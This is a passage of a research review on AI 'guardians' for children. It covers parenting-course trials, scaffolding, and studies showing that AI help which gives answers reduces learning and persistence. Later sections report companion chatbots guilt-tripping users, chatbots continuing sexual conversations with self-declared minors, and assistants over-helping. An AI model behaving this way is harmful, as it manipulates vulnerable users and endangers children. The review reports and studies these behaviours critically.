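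Joussemet, Mageau and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of the How-to Parenting Program on Child Mental Health*, tested the course with 293 parents at 15 primary schools in Montréal. They randomly assigned half to take it immediately and half to wait until the study ended 14 months later. *How-to parenting program* (Mageau, Joussemet and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper on the same trial, found that the course increased parents' autonomy support and that the gain lasted a year. Warmth also improved, but only among parents who were less warm to begin with, and the same may be true of structure.

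The children changed less. Right after the course, parents who had taken it reported fewer behaviour problems, such as defiance and aggression, than parents who were still waiting to take it (*d* = −0.21). The difference remained at six months but was no longer statistically significant at twelve. The course made no detectable difference to anxiety, low mood or withdrawal at any point (*d* = −0.03 right after it ended).

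Reports of anxiety and low mood fell by 0.44 standard deviations among parents who took the course, and by 0.40 among parents who were only waiting for it. Without the waiting group, the whole improvement could have been credited to the course. An earlier study of the same course found large improvements in both mood and behaviour, but it had no comparison group. Much of that improvement may have happened anyway, as with Ortiz's four patients, if families signed up at a low point. In the Montréal trial, more than a third of the children started with scores in the borderline range for behaviour or mood problems, about five times the usual share.

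The share of children with borderline behaviour problems fell from 37% to 17% within a year of the course, which Joussemet and colleagues find encouraging. It also fell in the waiting group, from 37% to 22%, so the course's effect is closer to 5 percentage points than to 20.

The real effect could be larger or smaller than the trial suggests. At least 20 of the waiting parents read some of the book, and excluding them raises the effect on behaviour from 0.21 to 0.33. But parents who buy a parenting book while waiting for a course may differ from the rest, so excluding them makes the groups less comparable. The trial could instead overstate the effect, because the parents who rated the children knew whether they had taken the course, and those who had given up seven evenings for it may have wanted to see improvement. Only about 4% of the families the researchers contacted took part, and 74%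 of participating parents had a university degree, compared with 31% in the province.

The lack of an effect on anxiety is consistent with the surveys. Bradshaw and colleagues found a correlation of −0.21 between autonomy support and negative feelings. If that correlation were entirely causal and the course raised parents' autonomy support by half a standard deviation, children's negative feelings would have fallen by about 0.1 standard deviations. The trial's margin of error was a little under 0.2 in either direction, so it could easily have missed an effect of that size. The result does make a large benefit unlikely, at least within a year.

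Other courses offered to all parents have done no better at reducing children's anxiety and depression. Joussemet and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which such courses did not reduce either significantly more than comparison conditions did (*d* = 0.11). They found only one earlier randomised trial of such a course specifically for parents of school-aged children, and that course changed neither behaviour nor mood.

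A newer trial should deal with one of the main weaknesses, wishful reporting by parents. Joussemet's team plans to compare the same course with a different parenting programme in 320 vulnerable families with preschool children, according to DecenTrialz's *Improving Preschoolers' Mental Health*, a registry entry from June 2024. Parents in both groups will have invested time in a course, so this bias should affect both about equally.

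On current evidence, autonomy support is a sensible default. It requires little of parents, it probably improves children's behaviour somewhat, and nothing in these studies suggests that it harms them. The evidence that it prevents anxiety or depression is much weaker.

### How much help to give

The course also teaches parents to respect a child's struggle instead of rushing in with answers. But timing matters, because a parent who helps too soon takes over the task and waiting too long leaves the child stuck. Research on tutoring offers a more exact rule for when to help.

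*Scaffolding* is help fitted to what a learner can't yet do alone, and *fading* is gradually withdrawing that help as the learner improves. In 1975 the British psychologists David Wood and David Middleton published a study of mothers helping three- and four-year-olds build a pyramid from interlocking wooden blocks. They sorted the mothers' help into five levels, from general encouragement to a full demonstration. This work led to the rule of *contingent tutoring*, which is to give a bit more help after a failure and a bit less after a success.

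To see how it works, suppose the girl is four and is doing a jigsaw with her father. He has five levels of help:

1. He encourages her in general terms: "What could you try next?"
2. He gives a specific hint: "Look for a piece with a straight edge."
3. He points to the right piece.
4. He turns the piece the right way round and lays it beside the gap.
5. He fits the piece while she watches.

He starts at level 1 and moves one level at a time.

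| Attempt | Help he gives | What she does | His next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| First piece | Level 1 | Pushes a piece into the wrong gap | Up to level 2 |
| First piece again | Level 2 | Picks another wrong piece | Up to level 3 |
| First piece again | Level 3 | Fits it | Down to level 2 |
| Second piece | Level 2 | Finds it and fits it | Down to level 1 |
| Third piece | Level 1 | Tries two pieces, and the second fits | Say nothing |
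| Fourth piece | None | Fits it | Say nothing |

The father adjusts his help to her successes and failures, so he doesn't need to know in advance how good she is at jigsaws. If she improves, he gives less help without having to decide separately to withdraw it.

The rule can lead to frequent failure. Suppose the girl always succeeds at level 3, always fails at level 2, and isn't improving yet. Her father will then alternate between the two levels, and she will fail half of her attempts. With a jigsaw, each failure takes a few seconds and may teach her something. No parent would accept the same failure rate at a roundabout, so the rule suits tasks where mistakes do little harm.

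In practice, good tutors are less mechanical. *Help seeking, learning and contingent tutoring* (Wood and Wood, 1999) describes a tutor who shows the learner the next step after about three increasingly explicit hints. If the learner needed a lot of help on one problem, the tutor may also offer help on the next without waiting for the learner to fail.

People find the rule hard to follow, mostly because holding back is hard. In *The Why?*, a talk first given in 2002, Wood (2021) argues that seeing someone struggle with something we can do ourselves creates a strong urge to step in. Wood thinks resisting this urge all day is one reason teachers of young children are exhausted by the end of it. The father with the jigsaw has to keep himself from helping while his daughter tries the same wrong piece for the third time.

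### Does fading lead to independent skill?

In Wood and Middleton's study, children whose mothers followed the rule more closely did better when they later built the pyramid alone. This was only a correlation, and it may be easier for mothers to give quick learners the right amount of help. In 1978, Wood, Middleton and Heather Wood therefore ran an experiment in which a tutor taught children of the same age the task in one of four ways: with contingent help, with only spoken instructions, with only demonstrations, or by switching between instructions and demonstrations. The children who had contingent help did best on their own afterwards.

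That is the best evidence here that adjusting help builds independent skill, but it comes from small groups of young children, one construction task and a test soon after the teaching. The experiment also tested the rule as a whole, so contingent help might have worked better because the tutor increased help at the right moments, withdrew it at the right moments, or both. To isolate the effect of fading, a study would have to compare tutors who raise and lower their help with tutors who raise it in the same way but never lower it.

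Wood's talk describes a child who uses fading to help another child. Two six-year-olds are working out whether they have enough money to buy an eraser for 18 pence. The boy counts a ten-pence coin as one, so he comes up short. The girl shows him how to start at ten and count on, then stays quiet while he tries. The next day, he can do a range of similar tasks alone. Wood had chosen children who were on the verge of understanding, and most of the other helpers were less skilled, so the case illustrates well-judged help but doesn't show how often it works.

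Wood and Wood also built the rule into a computer program called QUADRATIC, which taught algebra to 42 pupils aged 14 and 15 in two sessions of 30 to 50 minutes. The program had five levels of hint. After a level 3 hint, a pupil who succeeded would get a level 2 hint next, and one who asked for more help would get a level 4 hint. Unlike a human tutor, the program couldn't detect whether a pupil was confused or thinking, so it gave substantial hints only on request.

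Weaker learners are often less aware that they need help, or more reluctant to ask for it, which is a known drawback of waiting for requests. In this study, asking seemed to matter most for them. Among pupils who knew little algebra at the start, those who asked for help more often did better on paper tests taken without the program, the last about four weeks later, while those who made more errors did worse. Errors made no difference to the results of stronger pupils, though the gap between the two groups could be due to chance.

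Among pupils with similar prior knowledge, those who worked more slowly and waited longer before asking for help learned more. Perhaps they used the time to think, or perhaps careful pupils both wait longer and learn more. Wood and Wood had no comparison group using the same program with a different rule for giving hints, so they can't separate the benefit of contingent help from the habits of the pupils who used it well.

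## What happens to learning and persistence when help is always available?

Wood and Wood's pupils used the algebra program for less than two hours in total, whereas an AI guardian would offer a child help all day, for years. In most experiments that tested this, people who could get complete answers from an AI whenever they liked did worse once they had to work alone. AI that mostly gives hints has done less harm and has helped in some classrooms, but many students ignore it.

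### When an adult finishes the puzzle

In 2021 the psychologists Julia Leonard, Allyson Mackey and colleagues published experiments on a simpler version of the problem, with an adult in place of the AI. The adult either took over a puzzle from a four- or five-year-old or taught the child how to continue. The researchers then measured how long the child kept trying at a different challenge alone. Children gave up sooner if the adult had taken over.

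Unlike surveys of overprotective parents, these experiments can show cause and effect. But they lasted minutes, so they don't show that years of adults taking over make a child less persistent.

Leonard has since begun to study whether parents who find a child's struggle more physically stressful are more likely to take over. Such a link would fit Wood's remark about how hard it is to watch someone fail at something easy. AI assistants don't feel this stress, but companies train them to be helpful, which can also lead them to take over. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) examines when AI models intervene in a person's reasoning and how much they reveal, and concludes that they help too much.

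Mackey's rule for parents, quoted by LA School Report, is "Do not step in until your child asks for help." When her daughter is working on a puzzle or homework, Mackey often makes herself look busy by reading or washing the dishes, so that the girl tries for longer before interrupting.

Children may try on their own first partly because asking a busy mother takes effort, and she may say "try again first". Asking an AI takes almost no effort. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) varied the cost of asking a simulated AI assistant for help with logic puzzles. People asked more often when the cost was lower, and those who asked for help did worse after it was withdrawn. Weaker players may have asked more often, so the second finding doesn't prove that asking for help caused the worse performance.

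### Fifteen minutes with an AI that knows the answers

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. It reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, starting with ones like 5/6 − 1/3. Some had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone.

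Participants who had used the sidebar solved 57% of those three problems, compared with 74% for participants who had worked alone throughout. Sidebar users also skipped more of the problems, 20% compared with 11% for those who had worked alone. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

This first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass that test by copying its answers. They excluded 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, so the comparison group lost many of its weakest members.

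In the second experiment, with 667 people, the researchers tested everyone's skill before the AI became available. The gap in final scores was smaller, with the AI group answering 71% of questions correctly against 77% for the other group (*d* = 0.20), and the difference in skipping (10% against 7%) could be chance. A third experiment used reading passages from practice material for the SAT, an American college admission test. The AI group answered 76% of the final questions correctly, against 89%, and skipped 8%, against 1%. The AI group did worse without help in all three experiments, but the evidence on giving up is less consistent.

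How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the AI.

But people chose how to use the AI. The 12% who said they had ignored it solved 89%, far more than the 77% in the group without one. An AI they ignored can't have taught them anything, so they were probably keener or more able from the start, even though the groups had not differed clearly on an easy pretest. The people who asked for answers were probably a little less keen or able. If they accounted for the whole six-point loss in the second experiment, they lost about 10 points each, which is still a lot for a quarter of an hour.

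A commenter on Glessmer's blog post *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (2026) points out that participants earned the same few dollars however hard they tried, which rewarded them for finishing fast. Both groups were paid this way, so the flat payment can't by itself explain why one group did worse, but it may have made the difference larger than it would be among people who wanted to learn fractions.

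Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the drop in persistence. After an AI has solved problems in seconds, working alone may seem slower and harder than it used to. People who rely on an AI also miss the chance to find out what they can do without it. A simpler explanation is that the group without AI had more practice. We can't tell from the experiments which explanation is right. They also measured performance only in the minutes after the AI was removed, so any loss of motivation might be gone by the next morning.

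### A button that shows the best move

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani ran a much longer study, in which they gave 216 chess club members a training app for 12 weeks. All had trained for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger, according to Glessmer.

According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the researchers' description of the app, learners played against a chess program set to their level. At certain important positions, the app alerted them that there was a best move to find, without revealing it. After they moved, it either confirmed that they had found it or showed them what they had missed and why.

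One randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move whenever they wanted it. After 12 weeks, the learners with the button had improved by 30% and those without it by 64%, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the difference remained when the researchers retested them weeks later.

During training, the learners with the button played better at first, but the others eventually caught up. A parent who looked at the early results would have thought the button was helping.

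The group with the button also played 24% fewer training games. If learning were proportional to the number of games, that alone would have cut a 64% gain to about 49%. Less practice could therefore explain a little under half of the gap, and the rest would come from learning less in each game. Asking for the move hurt learning when the position was difficult but within the learner's reach, and made little difference when the move was obvious or the position was far too hard. An AI guardian would need a good idea of what a child can almost do, because ready answers would hinder her learning most there.

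Even the group with the button improved more than club members who had no access to the app. Those members weren't chosen at random, so the players in the trial may just have been keener. Still, a child who has nobody to practise with may have no realistic alternative to a flawed AI trainer.

### Why they pressed it anyway

These learners were motivated, and they knew how using the button affected them. One said, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." Yet requests for help rose from about five per game in the first week to 11 in the last.

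The most likely reason is that pressing the button solves the problem on the board at once, while the tiny loss of skill it causes appears weeks later. No single press does noticeable harm, so there is never an obvious moment to stop. Hamsa Bastani compares this to keeping a jar of cookies in the kitchen and planning to eat only one. The app also had a leaderboard that ranked learners partly on performance, which may have made it harder for them to accept a bad move for the sake of learning.

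Asking for help may also be self-reinforcing, because a player who has practised less finds the next hard position harder and has more reason to ask. Many players also said that using the button made training less rewarding, which would help explain why they played fewer games.

Both strong and weak players overused the help button. Motivation helped, but even the most motivated players learned less with the button than without it. A warning about shortcuts alone therefore seems unlikely to keep a ten-year-old from using an AI to finish her homework.

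When the researchers asked the learners with the button what kind of training they would choose in future, 40% chose to have no tips at all, the most popular answer. Glessmer thinks they wanted to avoid the temptation. If so, some children might welcome a limit on help, provided they could agree to it before they were stuck.

Bastani recommends making learners wait perhaps 30 seconds for a hint, or capping the number of requests. The chess trial didn't test either idea, and another experiment suggests that restrictions can backfire. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* describes Fischer, Rau and Rilke's study of 334 university students preparing for an economics exam. Students who could use an AI tutor throughout scored about 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to read without it first. The researchers think that free access let students work the AI into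 their reading gradually, while restricted access led to bursts of questions. However, these students had to understand an unfamiliar textbook chapter, and the AI couldn't pass the exam for them.

### The Turkish mathematics experiment

Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues had already found something similar among schoolchildren. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024) describes their experiment with high school students in Turkey, about 1,000 of them according to Edutopia's *How AI Vaporizes Long-Term Learning* (2025). Some students practised mathematics with plain GPT-4, which would solve a problem if asked. Others used GPT Tutor, a version instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. A comparison group had no AI.

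*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* reports that students given plain GPT-4 did 48% better than the comparison group on practice problems, but 17% worse on an exam without the AI. Bastani and colleagues concluded that the students had used GPT-4 as a "crutch".

GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and removed nearly all of the harm. This is the best evidence that holding back the answer matters, because the two AI groups used the same underlying model for the same work. But GPT Tutor's instructions also included the teachers' solutions and advice on common mistakes, so it was probably more accurate too.

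GPT Tutor's hints prevented a drop in exam scores, but the students who had them did no better on the exam than those without any AI, despite much better practice scores. A parent who judged an AI guardian by the homework it helped to finish would overestimate how much the child had learned with either version.

University students seem to have the same trouble with memory. *ChatGPT as cognitive crutch* describes an experiment by André Barcaui in which students studied either with unrestricted ChatGPT or without it, then took a surprise test 45 days later. Dolan (2026) reports in *ChatGPT acts as a cognitive crutch that weakens memory, new research suggests* that those who had used ChatGPT remembered less.

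Data on how students ordinarily study fit these experiments. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics course, covering 3.2 million learning interactions. Since generative AI arrived, students have spent less time on problems and learned less. Other things happened in those ten years, including the pandemic, so AI may not be the whole cause.

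### AI tutors in real courses

Trials of AI tutors in 2026 have had mixed results. One of the most encouraging is Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), which covers 1,763 students aged 13 or older in Sierra Leone. Teachers in randomly chosen classrooms built half of their mathematics lessons around the Guided Learning mode of Google's chatbot Gemini. After eight weeks, their students scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than students in ordinary lessons, with a margin of error from 0.03 to 0.49.

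Gemini gave a direct solution in only 2.1% of its messages and asked guiding questions in 76.4%. Teachers also chose the goal of each lesson, wrote opening questions for the chatbot, had students share devices in pairs and led a class discussion afterwards. The trial tested Gemini and the teachers' work together, so it can't show what a student would gain from using Gemini alone at home.

Students who started out stronger gained more. The reported trend implies a gain of about 0.45 for a student who started one standard deviation above average, but only about 0.06 for one who started one standard deviation below. The children who most need an AI guardian are more like the second student.

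*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested an AI tutor that students could use or ignore. Over two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools, randomly chosen grades used Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, in their daily remedial mathematics sessions. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, was one click away and wouldn't give answers. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without the AI.

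The students mostly didn't use the tutor. They messaged Khanmigo in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and only 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but students didn't message it more often. "The issue is that most students don't use it [as a good tutor]," Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat.

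Access alone may not be enough to improve learning at universities either. When a selective university in Chile encouraged econometrics students to use an AI assistant made for their course, more of them reported using it, but their midterm results didn't improve. Before the final exam, students received guidance on using the assistant to learn. They then used it more like a tutor, and their exam performance improved.

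*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range of 0.06 to 0.59. Instructors designed the AI tools for their own classes, and the scores came mostly from supervised paper exams, where students couldn't use AI.

A British trial found a similar gain among teenagers revising for GCSE science, the exams pupils take at about 16. Pupils with an AI tutor called Medly scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than those who revised as usual, according to *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026). But 31% of the pupils did not take the final test, and more dropped out of the comparison group than the Medly group. The true gain could be larger or smaller if different kinds of pupils dropped out of each group.

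### Help that teaches and help that replaces effort

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) argues that learning depends on how the work of reasoning is divided between the person and the AI. That fits most of these results. The main ones can be compared by who starts the help, whether it gives the answer and when the learners were last tested:

| Help | Learners | Who starts it | Gives the answer? | Last test | Unaided result |
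|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 sidebar | Adults | Learner | Yes | Minutes later | Worse in all three experiments |
| Chess app with button | Adults and under-19s | App and learner | Yes, on request | Weeks later | 30% gain |
| Chess app without button | Adults and under-19s | App | Only after the move | Weeks later | 64% gain |
| Plain GPT-4 | High school students | Learner | Yes | Soon after practice | 17% worse |
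| GPT Tutor | High school students | Learner | No, hints | Soon after practice | About the same as without AI |
| Gemini in lessons | Aged 13 and over | Teacher | Rarely | End of eight weeks | 0.26 better |
| Khanmigo | Middle school students | Learner | No | Each term for two years | 0.06 to 0.08 better |

The clearest pattern in the table is that every kind of help that gave learners the solution before they had tried the problem was associated with worse results than its comparison. Suppose the girl from the walk, now twelve, is stuck on a fraction problem. Telling her "It's 1/2" finishes her homework, while asking "What could you turn both fractions into?" leaves the thinking to her. She may well prefer to be told the answer, and her homework will look better if she is.

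The evidence is less clear on whether the learner or the system should start the help. In the chess trial, only the requested help revealed the move, so the trial can't separate the harm of asking from the harm of being told the move. Reports still tend to present it as evidence against help on request. A fairer test would have added a group with a button that gave only a hint. In Wood and Wood's algebra study, where the program offered graded hints, weaker pupils who asked more often learned more. The harm in the chess trial therefore probably came from being shown the move, not from asking for help.

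But when AI helps only on request, learners ask too much if answers are easy to get, and many hardly ask at all if it gives only hints, as in Tennessee. Help that arrives automatically after a mistake might avoid both problems. *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, by Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, found that AI help built into mathematics practice made students more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake. Evidence that they remembered more later was much weaker. Oreopoulos and Low describe the gain on a test one week later as small and imprecise.

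None of these AI trials covers the early years of a guardian's work. The takeover experiments involved four- and five-year-olds, but the school trials start at about age 11. The 1,222 people in the persistence experiments were all adults, who had learned fractions long before they used an AI. Missed practice could matter more for a child who is still learning fractions and has no earlier skill to fall back on. The follow-ups are also short. The Tennessee trial lasted two years, but students were tested while the programme was still running. The longest gap between studying with an AI and being tested without it was 45 days, in Barcaui's study.

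Gradually withdrawing help has been tested least. Access to GPT-5 ended abruptly between one fraction problem and the next. In the chess trial, the learners with the button took more help as the weeks went by. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that requests for solutions fell from 25% to 10% between the first and last weeks, but there it was the students who changed how they used the tutor, with their teachers in the room. Google and Fab AI's technical report puts answer-seeking at only 5% of conversations overall, so the two sets of figures must measure different things.

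None of the trials reviewed here compared an AI that reduces its help as a learner improves with one that keeps offering the same amount. An AI guardian would be well placed to reduce its help this way, since it could check its records for problems a child solved alone last month. It could also easily use those records to give her an answer before she thought to ask.

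## Which findings about parents apply to an AI guardian?

Findings about parents probably apply to an AI guardian if they depend on what the child gets to do, but less certainly if they depend on what the child thinks of the person helping. For example, a girl gets no practice judging whether a dog is friendly if her father or an AI guardian on her watch always does it for her. She could also pick up a fear of dogs from her father, but she may not pick one up from the AI.

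No one has compared parents with AI guardians, so this section relies heavily on inference. The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which children chose between a parent and ChatGPT, and from teenagers' accounts of *AI companions*, which are chatbots that companies sell as friends, confidants or romantic partners.

### Lost practice

When an adult or an AI helped by taking over the task, most learners became less persistent or less able to work on their own. Because this happened with both kinds of helper, the finding applies most directly to an AI guardian.

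The harm could be greater with an AI guardian. A child with an overprotective father still has to manage without him at school, on the bus and at her friend's house, but a guardian worn on her wrist could help her in all those places. This is an inference, because no trial has given children help in every part of their day.

### Fear

A father who is afraid of dogs can pass the fear on to his daughter in several ways. She may inherit an anxious temperament, see the fear on his face when a dog comes near, or hear him say that dogs bite. An AI guardian shares no genes with her and has no face to watch. *Rethinking Young Children's Social Information Processing* also points out that neither lived experience nor personal stakes shape what conversational AI produces. The first two ways should therefore not apply to a guardian, though it could still convey fear through its tone if the company gives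 it a worried voice.

A parent's spoken warnings can make a child more afraid, and a watch can give far more of them than a parent can. If it gave five on each ten-minute walk, twice a day for 200 days a year, the girl would hear 2,000 a year. She might learn to ignore them, or she might conclude that the street is full of threats. Nobody has tested which is more likely.

The father could also pass his fear on to her through the settings, if he turns every alert up to the maximum. A timid child might lead a machine to protect her more, as timid children seem to do with their mothers. If she keeps asking whether a dog is safe, and the system starts telling her before she asks, she loses the chance to find out for herself.

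### What help says about the child

When a parent takes over, a child may conclude that the parent doubts the child's ability to cope, though the speech experiments gave mixed results on this.

Help from a machine might carry no such message if everyone gets it. Few drivers take a satnav's directions as a comment on their ability, because it gives directions to everyone. But a guardian with years of records would fit its help to one child. If the girl's watch gives her directions at the corner and her friend's doesn't, she could reasonably infer that the system rates her as worse at finding her way. So personalised help may be better for learning but also more discouraging.

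A guardian could also make her feel distrusted, but she would probably blame her father, who bought it and switched it on. The reasons he gives her may matter more than anything the software does.

### Orders, guilt and being watched

The painting experiment suggests that children are less bothered by rules when someone explains them. Software can give an explanation every time, while a stressed parent may not, so this part of autonomy support might be easier for a machine. But if the guardian explains its concern and then does the same thing whatever the child answers, the child still has no choice.

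Some AI companions guilt-trip their users. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) describes chatbots that act upset when a user plans to be away. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing that the chatbot wasn't real. If a parent acted this way, psychologists would call it psychological control.

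Companies can avoid it. OpenAI's rules for under-18s already bar ChatGPT from implying that it has feelings. Goldsmiths' *How do AI chatbots respond to children’s emotional vulnerability?* finds that some chatbots respond to vulnerable children like tools, while others act like emotionally immersive companions.

A guardian might also deter misconduct, as tracking apps may, but only if the child expects it to report the misconduct to someone who can intervene.

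### A parent or ChatGPT?

A guardian's warnings and advice matter only if children take them seriously. In an experiment at Uppsala University in Sweden, published in September 2026, Kim Astor, Gustaf Gredebäck and colleagues tested 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds (SmarterArticles, *Mum or the Machine*, 2026). The results suggest that many six-year-olds would at least ask a guardian for advice.

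Each child could reach a parent in a nearby room by smartphone or talk to ChatGPT on an iPad. The researchers had given ChatGPT the child's name and interests, and the child first chatted with it for about five minutes. The child then got 21 questions and chose whether the parent or ChatGPT should answer each one. Seven were about facts, such as how far away the moon is; seven were about the child's own life, such as their first word; and seven were about understanding people, such as what it means if someone looks at you a lot but doesn't say anything.

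The researchers scored the choices from −7 (always the parent) to 7 (always the AI). Converted into numbers of questions, the averages are:

| Questions about | Six-year-olds chose the AI | Eight-year-olds chose the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 4.6 times out of 7 | 4.5 times out of 7 |
| Other people | 4.9 times out of 7 | 4.9 times out of 7 |
| The child's own life | 2.2 times out of 7 | 1.4 times out of 7 |

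The children turned to ChatGPT about as readily to understand people as to learn about the moon. The researchers had made no prediction, because either outcome seemed plausible. But the answer to a question about a staring classmate can't be looked up, because it depends on who the classmate is and what happened at break. A parent may know these things, and ChatGPT did not.

Of the 35 eight-year-olds, 94% said the AI could make mistakes, but only one said their parent knew more than it did. A six-year-old explained the AI's mistakes by saying "he just lied", as if it had intended to deceive. Children who see an AI this way might well take a guardian's help as a judgement on them.

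Another child said, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me." A lifelong guardian would also have a lot of information about the child, since its records could go back to the child's first word. Children may have favored their parents on personal questions only because ChatGPT had no history with the children. Or they may prefer to talk about themselves with someone who loves them, in which case they would still favor their parents over a lifelong guardian. Repeating the experiment with an AI that had a year of history with each child would help show which explanation is right.

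The experiment used one AI system in one Swedish university city, and the AI may have appealed to children partly because it was new. The researchers also didn't ask the children to explain their choices. Children may also choose to ask an AI without trusting its answers more. *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants* describes a small earlier study in which five- and six-year-olds asked an Amazon Echo more questions about obscure animals than they asked a person, but showed no significant preference for its answers.

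Younger children may need less persuading to go to a parent instead of an AI guardian. *Children’s learning preferences for platforms and human informants* cites research in which four- and five-year-olds preferred to learn facts from people rather than voice assistants. That research used older technology, so it may underestimate the appeal of current AI.

### What teenagers say they gain

The closest evidence on long relationships with an AI comes from teenagers, though few of them use products built for such relationships. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 for *Talking to machines*. It found that 78% had used an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, but only 8% had used an AI companion.

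Children can also come to confide in AI assistants. *Who's Raising Our Children* (Leaver, 2026) reports that 54% of the children surveyed used AI for personal or social reasons. Most of those who discussed personal issues with it had first used it for something else, such as homework or entertainment. A child could easily come to confide in a guardian that started out as a tutor.

In *What Parents Can See*, Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,628 Reddit posts about young people's use of AI for company, support or roleplay. Of these, 1,489 came from two forums for teenagers and 139 from six forums for parents. The researchers used an AI model to sort the posts by topic and checked its sorting against human judgements on 100 of them.

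More of the teenagers' posts described a benefit (40%) than a risk (31%). The most common benefit was emotional support, which appeared in 27% of posts. Some teenagers said that regular talks with a chatbot had eased their depression or made them less lonely. Others valued an AI that was always there, remembered what they told it and answered kindly. One had no family to confide in. Another realised, through talking to a chatbot, that what they had thought was bullying was sexual assault.

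Namvarpour and colleagues found similar accounts. One user practised romantic conversations with an AI and found the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. Another tried out different pronouns and found it less awkward than doing so with a person. A third found it easier to describe panic through a made-up scene than to explain it directly. Some users objected to blanket age limits because they had been using an app to cope and suddenly lost access.

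Parents mostly described benefits for younger or neurodivergent children, such as an autistic child who kept up long conversations with an AI.

These accounts are useful evidence of what teenagers look for and sometimes can't find elsewhere. They can't show that chatbots relieve depression, because nobody knows how the same teenagers would have felt without the chatbots. The accounts of harm have the same weakness, so it would be unfair to believe those and dismiss the accounts of benefit.

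### When reliance goes too far

Teenagers raised attachment and dependence more often than any other risk, in 19% of the posts that Berkane and colleagues studied. One teenager described a session of about 40 hours over two days without sleep or food.

Namvarpour and colleagues looked more closely at dependence. They used software to group 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts by subject, then read and interpreted the groups themselves. Users described giving up sleep, schoolwork and time with people. One kept choosing the chatbot over revising for upcoming exams. Another did well in several hard classes but felt no happiness about it, and was still thinking about the chatbot while the teacher spoke. Few parents would worry about this student, because the school report would look fine.

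Some users also described chatbots that became sexual when asked to be a parent figure, or that continued sexual conversations after a user said they were underage. Either behavior would disqualify a system meant to protect children.

The study doesn't show how common dependence is, because the researchers searched for posts with words suggesting attachment, distress or overuse, and set the software to favour quotations about dependence. They also had to infer the writers' ages from clues such as mentions of school and parents. In a check on 1,000 posts, about 95% of those the software labelled as teenagers' matched the reference labels, but it missed about a quarter of the teenagers' posts.

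Private conversations give a less selective picture than forum posts, though so far only for adults. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. It found behaviour suggesting overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking support or deferring to the AI's judgement, in 63.2% of the conversations, but visible harm in only 10.5%. Heavy reliance therefore often occurs without obvious harm, but the true rate of harm could be higher because users won't always mention lost sleep or a neglected friend in the chat.

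### What parents miss

The two kinds of forum gave quite different accounts. The percentages show how many posts in each raised a topic:

| Topic | Teenagers' posts | Parents' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Use for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Romantic or sexual use | 25% | 36% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment and dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
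| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |

Berkane and colleagues attribute the gaps to what parents can see from outside. A parent may notice a light on at 2 a.m., and an explicit message stands out in a chat log. But a conversation about a fight with a friend leaves no sign outside the chat and looks ordinary to a parent who reads it. Parents therefore tend to miss conversations about emotional support, the topic the teenagers discussed most.

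This is plausible, but parents go to forums for help with problems, so a mother who knows that her son finds comfort in a chatbot has little reason to post about it. The teenagers and parents also came from different families, and some of the parents' posts were about small children. The 5% figure comes from only seven of 139 parents' posts.

A survey provides firmer evidence that parents miss some AI use altogether. According to The News International's *French parents underestimate children’s AI use, survey finds* (2026), 40% of French children aged 11 and 12 use general AI tools every week, but only 26% of parents realise it.

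If a guardian became a child's main confidant, parents might learn even less. One teenager on Reddit told everything to ChatGPT and nothing to parents or friends. Well-behaved teenagers tend to be those who tell their *parents* things, and nothing suggests that telling a machine has the same benefit. About 9% of posts in both kinds of forum raised the worry that AI replaces human contact. Other teenagers may tell an AI things they would never have told anyone, in which case it isn't replacing a conversation with a person.

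### What no parent brings

A guardian would differ from every parent in several ways that research on families can't capture.

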